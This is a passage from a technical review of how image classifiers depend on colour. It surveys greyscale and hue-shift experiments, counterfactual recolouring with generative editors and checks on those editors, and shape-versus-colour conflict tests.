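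The first copy's success may have collapsed because the model was fragile, rather than because it needed colour. Greyscale images were new to it, and randomly chosen spotlights also reduced its success to between 8 and 22 per cent. The second copy did well, but training with random colours made it worse at telling objects apart by colour. When a real robot had to choose between a red ball and a blue one of the same shape, this copy succeeded in 48.8 per cent of trials, against 78.8 per cent for the ordinary one, and about nine in ten of its failures came from grasping the wrong colour. A third version, for which Watanabe and colleagues varied everything except hue in training, reached 95 per cent.

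### Six datasets in greyscale and switched colours

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, used six datasets. Three contain many kinds of object (CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet), and three require finer distinctions between species of bird, kinds of flower and breeds of pet. They trained networks on images in their original colours, then tested them on unaltered images, greyscale copies and copies with the colour channels switched so that strawberries turn blue.

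The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. Each cell lists the accuracy on original, greyscale and switched images, in that order. "Pre-trained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

| Dataset | From scratch | Pre-trained | Pre-trained, with colour augmentation | Channel-switch pre-training |
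|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 / 29.9 / 22.9 | 61.4 / 34.1 / 31.5 | 60.1 / 36.7 / 34.7 | 60.2 / 37.8 / 45.8 |
| STL-10 | 70.3 / 64.1 / 52.5 | 88.1 / 80.6 / 73.5 | 88.0 / 83.3 / 80.9 | 87.2 / 84.0 / 85.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.9 / 19.4 / 15.5 | 47.5 / 24.4 / 22.0 | 47.4 / 27.4 / 28.3 | 44.2 / 25.8 / 32.1 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 61.4 / 12.4 / 6.0 | 77.4 / 31.0 / 17.6 | 75.1 / 38.9 / 34.1 | 71.5 / 45.4 / 69.9 |
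| Flowers (Oxford) | 92.0 / 16.9 / 9.7 | 97.4 / 64.8 / 56.3 | 97.5 / 78.8 / 76.4 | 97.2 / 85.4 / 96.2 |
| Pets (Oxford) | 68.6 / 47.8 / 31.8 | 88.5 / 72.1 / 61.6 | 88.2 / 72.9 / 68.2 | 87.2 / 77.7 / 85.8 |

On all six datasets, with and without ordinary pre-training, accuracy was highest on the original images, lower in greyscale and lowest with switched colour channels. Without pre-training, greyscale lowered accuracy by 6 points on STL-10 and by 75 on the flowers dataset. Three other architectures gave similar results, so Singh and colleagues concluded that reliance on colour depends more on the dataset than on the network.

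Pre-training helped most on flowers, where the share of accuracy retained in greyscale rose from 18 to 67 per cent. On STL-10 that share stayed at 91 per cent, so the higher greyscale score there reflects a better classifier rather than less reliance on colour. Colour augmentation, which randomly varies hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training, narrowed the gaps further but improved accuracy on the originals by at most a fraction of a point.

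For the last column, the researchers trained a pre-trained network on images with random colour changes and random channel switches, then trained it again on the originals only. This reversed the earlier order, and accuracy was now higher on switched images than on greyscale ones for every dataset. On birds, accuracy with switched channels rose to 69.9 per cent, from 17.6 per cent with ordinary pre-training. Much of the original drop in accuracy on switched images must therefore have come from their unfamiliarity, or from associations between colour and class that this training removed. Accuracy cannot distinguish these two causes because it does not show which wrong labels the network chose.

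Singh and colleagues justified channel switching with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. They used it to compare the histograms of each channel's values before and after an edit. On STL-10 the divergence was 0.06 for greyscale, 0.10 for switched channels and 0.30 for photographic negatives, which earlier researchers had used. The order was the same on the other datasets. These results support the claim that switching shifts the pixel values less than a negative does. Singh and colleagues also took them as a sign that switching better preserves shape and texture, but that does not follow, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. Scrambling the pixels' positions would destroy every shape in the image and still give a divergence of zero.

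The researchers also tested BagNet-9, a network that examines patches of 9 by 9 pixels and combines the evidence from them, ignoring how they are arranged. Such a patch covers about 8 per cent of a CIFAR-100 image but less than 0.2 per cent of one of the bird photographs, far too little to contain a bird's outline. Accuracy again fell in greyscale and fell further with switched channels, so colour matters even to a network that can use only local detail. Greyscale reduced accuracy less on STL-10 and pets than on the other datasets.

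### Larger training sets and newer models

Networks trained on ImageNet lose less accuracy, but still lose some. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained several versions of a ResNet-34 and tested them on greyscale images and on images with hues shifted in steps of 36 degrees. They also measured shape bias, the shape-and-texture ratio that Kim and colleagues criticise. A higher value means the network classified a larger share of images by shape.

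| Training | Original | Greyscale | Average over hue shifts | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 0.21 |
| With artistically restyled images | 72.2% | 62.5% | 62.3% | 0.43 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 49.5% | 50.6% | 0.57 |
| With guidance from an event-camera model | 69.7% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 0.38 |

Training on restyled images doubled the shape bias but did not change the greyscale score. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, produced the strongest shape bias and the worst results after recolouring. A high shape bias does not show that a network ignores colour. Kihara and colleagues suggest that a network that stops using fine texture may rely more on colour. The network in the bottom row lost only 5 points in greyscale. It learned partly from the outputs of a model trained on event-camera data, which record changes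 in brightness but not colour.

Training with random colour changes can now nearly eliminate a model's sensitivity to hue. Lengyel and colleagues found that hue shifts cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on flowers from 66.8 to 13.4 per cent without this training, but only from 68.8 to 68.4 per cent with it. On ImageNet, the training reduced the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2. A tester should also check such a model on a task where colour matters, as the example of the robot that confused red and blue balls shows.

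Results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, depend heavily on what the tester measures. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared CLIP's internal representations of artworks with those of greyscale copies. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was about 0.90, and the paper treats this as a small change. But CLIP gives an image the class name whose representation is most similar to the image's, so even a small change can alter the classification.

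In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), CLIP often misclassified oddly coloured fruit. Its accuracy on 37 classes fell from 81.0 per cent on ordinary pictures to 51.3 per cent on pictures found by searching the web for phrases such as "purple lemon". With a yellow aubergine, for example, its prediction shifted towards "lemon". The paper attributes the whole 30-point fall to colour, but the new pictures include sketches and drawings, and their objects and backgrounds differ from those in the ordinary pictures. Recolouring the original photographs would have isolated the effect of colour better.

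The effect also depends on the task. In *True Colours*, De Rooij (2026) trained separate classifiers for the artist, style and genre of paintings on top of one frozen vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Recolouring harmed classification least for genre, which concerns what a painting depicts. Hue shifts generally did less harm than greyscale, whereas Singh and colleagues found that switching channels did more harm than greyscale. However, a small hue shift changes colours far less than switching channels does.

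### Colour diagnosticity

Psychologists call an object colour-diagnostic when people strongly associate it with one colour, as they do bananas with yellow. Cars and books come in many colours, so colour does little to identify them. In the 1990s, Tanaka and Presnell found that colour helped people recognise highly colour-diagnostic objects such as fruit but had little effect for man-made objects such as aeroplanes. People named objects fastest in their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in wrong colours. Singh and colleagues modelled their experiment on this work.

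The benefit also depends on how fine a distinction people have to make. In *The Color “Fruit”*, Lewis, Pearson and Khuu (2013) showed people a fruit's typical colour before the fruit itself. This helped most when the fruit's colour was highly diagnostic, and when people had to identify the particular fruit rather than just its category. This may be relevant to Singh and colleagues' tests, where the largest losses were on birds and flowers, whose classes are closely related species or varieties.

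Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, also found colour to be the most important feature for the bird dataset. They trained separate networks on shape, texture and colour and measured how much each contributed to a combined prediction. Their result shows how useful colour is for telling the birds apart when a system has to process it separately, but an ordinary network might use colour more or less than this. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, report that models also differ between fields, with medical-imaging models emphasising colour and general vision models prioritising shape.

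People's colour associations are only a rough guide to which classes a network will get wrong. Hue shifts lowered the score of Lengyel and colleagues' network by 21 points on a dataset of cars. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) lists refrigerators and upright pianos among the ImageNet classes most sensitive to changes in saturation, and finds that a different set of classes is sensitive to greyscale. A network's sensitivity to colour depends on how closely colour and class went together in its training images, which the tester can measure by counting the colours in each class. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a dataset of the colours that people associate with words, could supply the human ratings for comparison.

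An average over all classes can hide a strong dependence on colour in a few of them. Suppose recolouring changes the prediction for 60 per cent of images in ten fruit classes and 2 per cent in ninety other classes. With equal numbers of images per class, the overall flip rate is 7.8 per cent, which is far from the rate in either group. But results for single classes are noisy. The flower test set has about 20 images per class, so a measured flip rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 points. Grouping classes by how diagnostic their colours are, before looking at the results, gives larger samples and prevents the tester from picking out classes that changed by chance.

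## Recolouring photographs with generative models

A program that draws a room has a setting for the object's hue, but a photograph comes with no such setting. Yin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Text-Guided Color Editing with Multi-Modal Diffusion Transformer*, describe an image as the output of a rendering function:

image = R(geometry, lights, base colours, materials, camera)

Many different scenes could produce the same photograph. A patch may look pink because the object is pink, or because red light is falling on a white one. To recolour the object properly, an editor has to estimate properties of the scene, such as its lighting, from the pixels.

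An object's colour also affects parts of a photograph outside its outline. When Yin and colleagues recolour a ball beside water, its reflection, the highlights and even small droplets on a glass surface change too. They consider an edit good if it changes only the chosen object's base colour and keeps the geometry, viewpoint, materials, and the position and strength of the lights the same. No simple formula does this for a photograph, so testers use generative models, which have learned from many images what shading and reflections usually go with a given colour.

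### Infer, set, generate

The edited photograph should show what this same picture would have looked like if the object had been green. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, write an image as x = g(ε, a). Here a lists the known attributes, such as the digit and its colour, and ε stands for everything else about this particular image, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. The edit has three steps, and causal inference has a name for each:

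1. Infer ε from the image and its present attributes (abduction).
2. Replace the old colour in a with the new one (action).
3. Run g again with the same ε and the new attributes (prediction).

Changing only the prompt tends to produce a different picture, even with the same random seed. When Yin and colleagues tried this with two generators, the results scored 0.58 and 0.72 against the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical edges. Their own method scored 0.85 and 0.92. It stores the generator's attention map from the first run, which records how much each part of the picture draws on the others, and reuses it in the second. It also copies the stored values for regions outside the object.

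There are several ways to infer ε. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses one network to compress the image into a short code and another to rebuild the image from it. Goyal and colleagues used a VAE to estimate causal concept effects. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) run these steps backwards, from the image to the noise, while giving the model the original attributes, then run them forwards with the new attributes. The recovered noise mostly records low-level structure, so they add a second code for the overall content and hold it fixed during generation.

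The more of the original photograph a generative model preserves, the less reliably it makes the requested edit. Monteiro and colleagues measured this on faces, using a model with 42 layers of hidden variables. When they inferred all 42 layers from the photograph, an edit that requested no change altered the image by only 3.7 on their distance scale, but edits to the smile scored 0.85 out of 1 for producing the requested expression. When they inferred only eight, the smile score rose to 0.93 and the unwanted change to 20.9. In a colour test, a generative model that preserves most of the original may recolour it too weakly, making the vision model's reliance on colour look smaller than it is. If the generative model preserves less, it may also alter the shape, and the tester could mistake the vision model's response to the altered shape for a response to colour.

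### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, build the separation into the generator itself. One network draws a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A second draws a sheet of the object's texture f, and a third draws a background b with no object in it. A fixed formula combines them at each pixel:

image = m × f + (1 − m) × b

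Each of the three networks takes a class label and random noise. They all get the same label during training but can get different ones afterwards, which can produce, for example, an ostrich shape with strawberry texture on a diving background.

The formula allows one network to draw the whole picture, so each network has its own penalty. The shape network's mask must be close to 0 or 1 everywhere and cover some but not all of the image. The texture network's output must resemble a grid of patches cut from inside the object, and the background network is penalised if a separate object-detecting network detects anything in its output. When Sauer and Geiger removed the texture penalty, the mask spread over nearly the whole image, and when they removed the background penalty, the mask almost vanished.

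This design doesn't need the inference step, because the tester chose the noise and can reuse it. However, both images in the pair are synthetic. In photographs, swapping the texture network's label changes surface pattern as well as colour, because the network produces them together. Plain coloured digits have no surface pattern, so the swap comes close to changing colour alone.

Sauer and Geiger used the images to train classifiers rather than test them, but their results are indirect evidence that the separation works. They coloured digits so that colour predicted the digit in training and was random in the test. An ordinary classifier scored 35.9 per cent on the test. Adding generated images with shuffled colours, labelled by shape, to the training set raised this to 95.1 per cent, whereas adding ordinary generated images raised it to only 40.7 per cent. If colour had still followed shape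 in the shuffled images, the classifier could have kept using colour. The effect was weaker on photographs. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for an output trained to classify shape in such images and 17 per cent for one trained to classify texture.

The photographs also look less real. They got 130 on the Inception Score, a common measure of the quality and variety of generated images, against 203 for BigGAN, the pre-trained generator that Sauer and Geiger started from. The texture sheet for a small bird may be mostly sky, and part of a dog's snout may remain in the background. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that a fixed set of networks doesn't extend to images with an unknown number of underlying factors. A survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), adds that the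 design can need a lot of computation. Computation seems the less serious problem, since Sauer and Geiger trained their model in 12 hours on one graphics card, although BigGAN's own training had already used far more. The fixed set of networks is directly a problem for colour, because splitting colour from texture would take another network and another penalty.

### Editing by degrees

Many newer editors are diffusion models that take a photograph and a written instruction. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use one to change a property gradually. At each step the editor predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and combines the two:

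prediction = without + s × (with − without)

The number s is called the guidance scale. At s = 0 the instruction has no effect, at 1 the editor uses the prediction made with the instruction, and above 1 it amplifies the difference between that prediction and the one made without the instruction. Penzel and Denzler turned a light-furred dog into a dark-furred one over a series of images by raising s from 1 to 15.

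They then ran a classifier on the whole series and calculated what they call the expected property gradient magnitude:

E = (1/n) × the sum over the n images of | slope of the output at that image |

The slope at each image comes from the model's outputs on neighbouring images in the series. Suppose five images give "cat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The slopes are 0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, so the score is 1.6/5 = 0.32. Comparing only the first and last images would show no change. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier whose estimate rises as brown hair turns grey and falls when it turns white, perhaps because many young people bleach their hair. They describe the score as an extension of the causal concept effect. Unlike that effect, it measures change per step, so two scores are comparable only if their series have the same number of steps and the same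 spacing.

In their main experiment, they sorted photographs of cats and dogs by fur colour and trained three classifiers: one on the original mixture, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The accuracies below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025).

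| Training images | Accuracy on the original mixture | Accuracy on dark cats and light dogs | Accuracy on light cats and dark dogs | Score for one dog | Did its class flip? | Average score for dark cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% | 0.0099 | No | 0.0015 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.0047 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.0031 |

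Both biased classifiers based their predictions on the dog's fur colour rather than on the animal itself. The scores for that one dog barely show this, because the unbiased classifier scored about 90 per cent as high. Its "cat" output also rose as the fur darkened, but not enough to change the predicted class. A score from a single image should therefore be reported with the predicted class. The difference is clearer in the average scores for all the dark-furred cats in the test set, which the editor lightened. On these, the biased classifiers scored two to three times as high as the unbiased one. Changing the brightness of the dog's background gave much smaller scores, between 0.00006 and 0.0006, and never changed the predicted class.

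Penzel and Denzler use a permutation test to check whether a score reflects a pattern or only noise. They shuffle the outputs among the images of a series 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. They call the real score significant if it would be rare among the shuffled scores, at a level of 1 in 100. Anyone copying the test should check for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. In a long series, a steady trend usually scores lower than its shuffled versions, because shuffling puts very different outputs side by side.

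All six results for the single dog were significant, including the tiny background effects. Significance therefore shows that the output varies systematically with the strength of the edit, but not how much the property matters or whether colour is responsible. Raising the guidance scale may also add artefacts or sharpen the image, and a sham edit at the same strength would help to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of colour.

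Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with six methods that highlight important regions of an image, testing how well each predicted whether changing the fur colour would flip the predicted class. For the two biased classifiers, the score was right 84 and 82 per cent of the time, and no other method got above 68 per cent. The comparison favours the score because it uses the model's outputs on the edited images, which also determine whether the class flips. The region methods used only changes in their heat maps. Heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but a marked patch of fur could matter for its colour, its texture or its outline.

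Two further experiments also edited a property that was largely colour. In a well-known skin-lesion dataset, some photographs of harmless moles include colourful patches. Penzel and Denzler trained four kinds of network on data where half the moles had patches, then blended patches into pictures of melanoma. The scores were at least eight times as high as for networks trained without patches, and the biased ResNet-18 began to classify the melanomas as healthy. This edit adds an object as well as colour, so it measures reliance on the whole patch.

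The other experiment followed classifiers of young and old faces through 100 rounds of training, testing them on a photograph of one young person whose hair the editor had turned grey. With one type of network, the score rose and fell sharply from round to round, although the network classified the original photograph correctly every time. A result for one saved copy of a model may therefore not hold for a copy saved a little later, at least on a single image.

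### Three checks on the editor

This only helps if the editor makes good edits, and for most photographs nobody has the true green version to compare with. Monteiro and colleagues instead test for properties that any correct counterfactual must have.

- **Composition:** setting an attribute to the value it already has should change nothing. The check is the distance between the original image and the result of this null edit, which works much like a sham edit.
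- **Effectiveness:** after the editor sets the hue to green, the image should be green. A separate classifier reads each attribute from the edited image, and the tester compares its reading with the intended value.
- **Reversibility:** changing red to green and back should return the original image, provided that the process that made the image loses no information. The check is again a distance.

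The table shows the results of the checks on coloured digits. The editors include a VAE and a GAN, which is a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. The editors in the first two rows are deliberately useless. All distances use the same scale, and lower is better. The hue error is in percentage points of the full hue range.

| Editor and its training images | Distance after a null edit | Digit read correctly after a hue edit | Hue error | Distance after changing the hue and back |
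|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | 0 | 99.2% | 33.0 | 0 |
| Draws a new digit, ignoring the input | 19.0 | 97.2% | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| GAN, hue unrelated to digit | 4.9 | 99.0% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| VAE, hue unrelated to digit | 6.3 | 99.4% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| VAE, hue follows digit | 11.2 | 98.8% | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| VAE, hue follows digit, 1% exceptions | 6.7 | 99.1% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| The same, with exceptions resampled to be common | 6.5 | 99.3% | 2.7 | 7.8 |

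An editor that does nothing passes composition and reversibility perfectly, and one that discards the original image passes effectiveness, so a tester needs to check all three. Small errors also build up. After ten null edits in a row, the output of another VAE in the study had drifted by 17.4, almost as far from the original as a new digit would be.

The lower rows matter most here because they show that an editor trained on images in which colour goes with class can learn the same shortcut as the classifier it is meant to test. When hue followed the digit closely, the VAE set hues badly and distorted the shape even during null edits. When 1 per cent of the images broke the pattern, most of the hue error disappeared. Sauer and Geiger describe the extreme case of a VAE that has only processed red zeros and can't produce a green one. The classifier that reads the attributes can learn the shortcut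 too. Monteiro and colleagues found that training it on the biased digits lowered its accuracy from 99.2 to 90.7 per cent, though the ranking of the editors hardly changed.

An editor could pass all three checks and still spoil a colour test by changing a digit's shape. For example, it might make the strokes thinner whenever it turns a digit green and thicker when it turns it back to red. The null edit would still change nothing, turning the digit back to red would restore the original, and the classifier would predict the right digit and colour. To catch this, the tester has to compare the outlines of the red and green versions.

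With photographs, the tester should also measure the resulting colour. *Inference-Time Loss-Guided Colour Preservation in Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes diffusion models as still unreliable at matching an exact colour in a chosen region. Some newer editors, such as the one in *Recolour What Matters* (2026), take the target colour as red, green and blue values instead of a word. Even so, colour is one of the easier things to edit. After screening candidate images, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) kept 120 of 135 for a task on animals' colours but only 110 of 302 for a counting task.

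Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automate the screening. A segmentation model marks the object, and an edit passes if more than 10 per cent of the pixels inside the marked area change and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside do. About a fifth of the failed edits pass on a second attempt, and they discard the rest. These limits are too loose for a colour test, since almost 30 per cent of the background could change. Their program also warps the edited image to line up with the original before comparing them, so it ignores small distortions. A colour test has to detect these distortions, because the classifier may be responding to the outline.

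### When a new colour should bring other changes

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, argue that an edit meant to show what an image would have looked like "if it had been green" should sometimes change more than colour. In one of their datasets, a digit's colour affects whether it has a blue bar across the top, and red makes the bar less likely. If a red 4 without a bar had been green from the start, it might have had one. Pan and Bareinboim calculate that a correct edit should add the bar with a probability of at least 0.12. Sauer and Geiger's network almost never added it. A VAE conditioned on the attributes tended to change the digit itself, which is a worse mistake, because digit and colour were correlated in its training images.

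Pan and Bareinboim can give only a range, from 0.12 to 1, because the data don't determine the probability. Their example with faces shows why. Suppose 20 per cent of young people and 40 per cent of old people have grey hair, and age causes the difference. If 100 young people grew old, 40 would end up grey. If the 20 who are already grey stayed grey, another 20 of the remaining 80 would have to turn grey, which is a quarter. If those 20 all lost their grey hair, 40 of the 80 would have to turn grey, which is half. The chance that a particular young person without grey hair would turn grey is between 0.25 and 0.5, and no number of photographs of different people would narrow that range. Pan and Bareinboim prove that, in general, images and labels cannot determine the full edited image, even with a correct diagram of what causes what. Their method instead keeps a chosen list of features, the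 "care set", within such ranges.

The narrower edit, which changes only colour, is usually the right one for testing reliance, because the wider edit may change the output through something other than colour. Monteiro and colleagues call an edit that changes one attribute and fixes the rest a partial counterfactual. Suppose a classifier uses only the bar. If the editor adds a bar to 12 per cent of the digits it turns green, the output may change on 12 per cent of the pairs, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses colour. If the bar is held fixed, the output never changes. Sauer and Geiger's network does not add the bar, which is an advantage in this test.

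The wider edit is better when the tester wants to know how a model will behave as objects change in the real world. A tomato that ripens from green to red also becomes softer and glossier. The tester needs images with all of these changes to find out whether a sorting machine will cope with ripe tomatoes, but needs images of unripe tomatoes with only the colour changed to red to find out whether the machine uses colour. Comparing the two results gives an idea of how much the other changes affect the machine's output.

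Even the narrow edit should change reflections of an object's colour, such as the red tint that a tomato casts on a white plate, because this tint comes from light reflected off the tomato.

A tester cannot reliably choose between these edits with an editor that works from written instructions. When asked to make hair grey, the editor may also add wrinkles if the two tended to appear together in its training images. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this limitation in their editor and recommend looking at the edited images, which works for changes a person can notice.

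## Changing shape while colour stays fixed, and setting the two in conflict

Changing the shape while keeping the colour fixed is easiest when a program drew the image, because the tester can run it again with the same colour and another shape, such as a red square instead of a red circle. Some other property always changes too. A circle covers only 79 per cent of the area of a square of the same width, so the square puts more red into the image. A square with the same area as the circle is 11 per cent narrower. It helps to compare the circle with both squares. A model that used only the amount of red would give the same output for the two shapes of equal area, and one that used only width would do so for the two of equal width. If the output changes in both comparisons, neither property alone explains it.

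Shape is harder to replace in photographs. Putting a tabby cat's fur on a dog's body, for example, would require a generative model, with the problems such editors bring. Most researchers disrupt the shape instead. This is a weaker edit because it removes evidence for the original class without adding evidence for another, as a new shape would.

### Shuffling and rotating patches

Patch shuffling cuts an image into a square grid and puts the pieces back in random order. Patch rotation turns each piece in place. Shuffling keeps every pixel value, so the amount of each colour stays the same. Rotation does too if the turns are multiples of 90 degrees.

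How much of an object's shape survives shuffling depends on the size of the patches relative to the object. An object's global shape is its outline and the arrangement of its parts, while its local shape is the contours of those parts. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 by 3 grid makes patches about 75 pixels across. A dog's ear or muzzle often fits inside one of these, so shuffling destroys the global shape but leaves much of the local shape. A 6 by 6 grid makes patches about 37 pixels across, which cut through most parts and leave mainly fur. A small bird might fit inside a single patch of the 3 by 3 grid, and shuffling would then only move it.

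Burgert and colleagues checked both edits on 800 photographs, using the 6 by 6 grid. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, edge structure scored 0.18 after shuffling and 0.29 after rotation, while two measures of texture stayed at 1.00. However, Jiang and colleagues found that sliding a whole image five pixels sideways also lowers the edge score sharply, although the object is just as easy to recognise. The texture measures are also limited because they cannot rise above 1 by definition, so they would not detect any fine detail that the edit adds.

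Shuffling adds a visible line wherever two unrelated patches meet. To measure the effect of these lines, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel strips along the patch boundaries of a shuffled image and laid them over the original. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each network kept. The "older" ResNet50 was trained on images altered only by random cropping and flipping, while the "modern" one was trained for longer with many more kinds of random change. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network.

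| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet50, older training | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 4 by 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 by 4 | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always lowers accuracy more than the grid lines alone do, so the lines can explain much of the effect but not all of it. On the finest grid, the lines alone lower accuracy about two thirds as much as the full shuffle for the modern ResNet50, about half as much for the older one, and about a seventh as much for ConvNeXtV2. Two networks with different scores after shuffling may therefore differ partly in how well they tolerate grid lines. The lines also interrupt the object's own edges a little, so some of the accuracy lost to them comes from damage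 to the shape.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the lines by using grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid and stretches the image smoothly between them. This warps the object's outline but keeps its parts connected. It still affects texture, lowering the two texture measures to about 0.81 at a typical setting.

### Shape against colour in image triples

A conflict test uses images whose colour and shape point to different answers, and records whether the model's prediction matches the colour or the shape. The idea comes from research on children. Psychologists show a child an unfamiliar object, give it a made-up name and ask which other objects have the same name. Children usually choose objects of the same shape, a tendency known as the shape bias.

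Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a version of this test to Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each test item is a set of three images:

- The probe is the object to name, such as a silver tuning fork.
- The shape match has the same shape and a different colour, such as a black tuning fork.
- The colour match has the same colour and a different shape, such as a silver guitar capo.

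(The paper's description of its first image set swaps the definitions of the two matches. The tuning-fork example, which comes from the second set, has them the right way round.)

The researchers ran all three images through the network and took the features from its last layer before the class scores. The probe then received the label of whichever match had the more similar features. The shape bias is

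B = (number of probes that receive the shape match's label) / (number of probes)

A value of 1 means the network always matches by shape, 0 means it always matches by colour, and 0.5 means it does each equally often. Inception scored 0.68 on 50 triples from a psychology laboratory and 0.97 on 30 triples that the researchers collected from the web. The laboratory set shows ten groups of objects on five backgrounds each, while the web images all have white backgrounds. Ritter and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to such differences between the image sets. A network's shape bias score therefore means little without the images used to measure it.

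They also trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. At the end of training, the copies had an average bias of 0.63 on the laboratory images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.96 on the web images, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Their classification accuracy was nearly identical, and the small differences in accuracy were barely correlated with the differences in bias (0.15 and −0.06). The bias also fluctuated during training, by up to three standard deviations. A standard deviation of 0.05 on 50 triples amounts to two or three triples, though the researchers call this variation large. It is still a good reason to test several copies of a model before drawing conclusions about a training method.

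This method compares a network's features without testing how it classifies the images. A network could give the two tuning forks similar features and still classify one differently when its colour changes. But the features matter to anyone who builds on them. When Ritter and colleagues trained a second network to learn new categories from Inception's features, it had almost the same bias, 0.70 and 1.00. They warn that such a system might do badly at telling fruit apart, where colour often matters more than shape.

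### Training on matched images only

Inception had learned from photographs, where neither colour nor shape predicts the class perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues studied what happens when both do. They added colours to a dataset of simple shapes on a black background, then selected training images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted which of three labels was correct. A network could classify every training image correctly by using any one of the four features.

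The test images broke these links. A small blue triangle might point to label 1 by its size, label 2 by its shape and label 3 by its colour, so the network's answer shows which feature it followed. The researchers tested a fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, training each ten times from different starting weights. All three followed colour almost every time. Only the ResNet's answers also showed some influence from the other features, most from size, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant feature. Removing a colour shortcut therefore does not guarantee that a network will turn to shape.

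Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how simple each feature is. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Nobody can compute this in general, so as a substitute they trained ResNets of different sizes to label the images by one feature and noted how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, a network needed to get more than 99 per cent of the training images right.

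| Feature | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

By this measure shape is about 15 times as complex as colour. Earlier theoretical work found that a network with randomly chosen weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. The probability that it computes a function f with complexity K is at most roughly 2^(−aK + b), where a and b do not depend on f. Solutions that use colour should then take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that use shape, so training is more likely to end at a solution that uses colour.

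To test this, the researchers first trained networks to use one of four features. They then added random changes to the weights and trained the networks again on images where all four features agreed. Networks that had used colour went back to colour even after large changes. Those that had used another feature increasingly switched to colour as the changes grew.

The evidence fits the explanation fairly well. The ResNet used the four features in order of complexity, which is one of 24 possible orders. In the experiment with altered weights, however, shape persisted longer than size, the reverse of what the parameter counts predict. The counts also depend on the type of network and on the images. Each object here had one flat colour on a black background, so a few pixels were enough to identify the colour. In photographs, shadows, coloured light and cluttered backgrounds make colour harder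 to identify, and it predicts the class less reliably. These networks' reliance on colour is therefore consistent with Inception's reliance on shape.

### Shape against texture

Most later conflict tests follow Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined photographs by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface patterns of another, producing, for example, an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, covering 16 everyday categories. For these images, shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, as described earlier.

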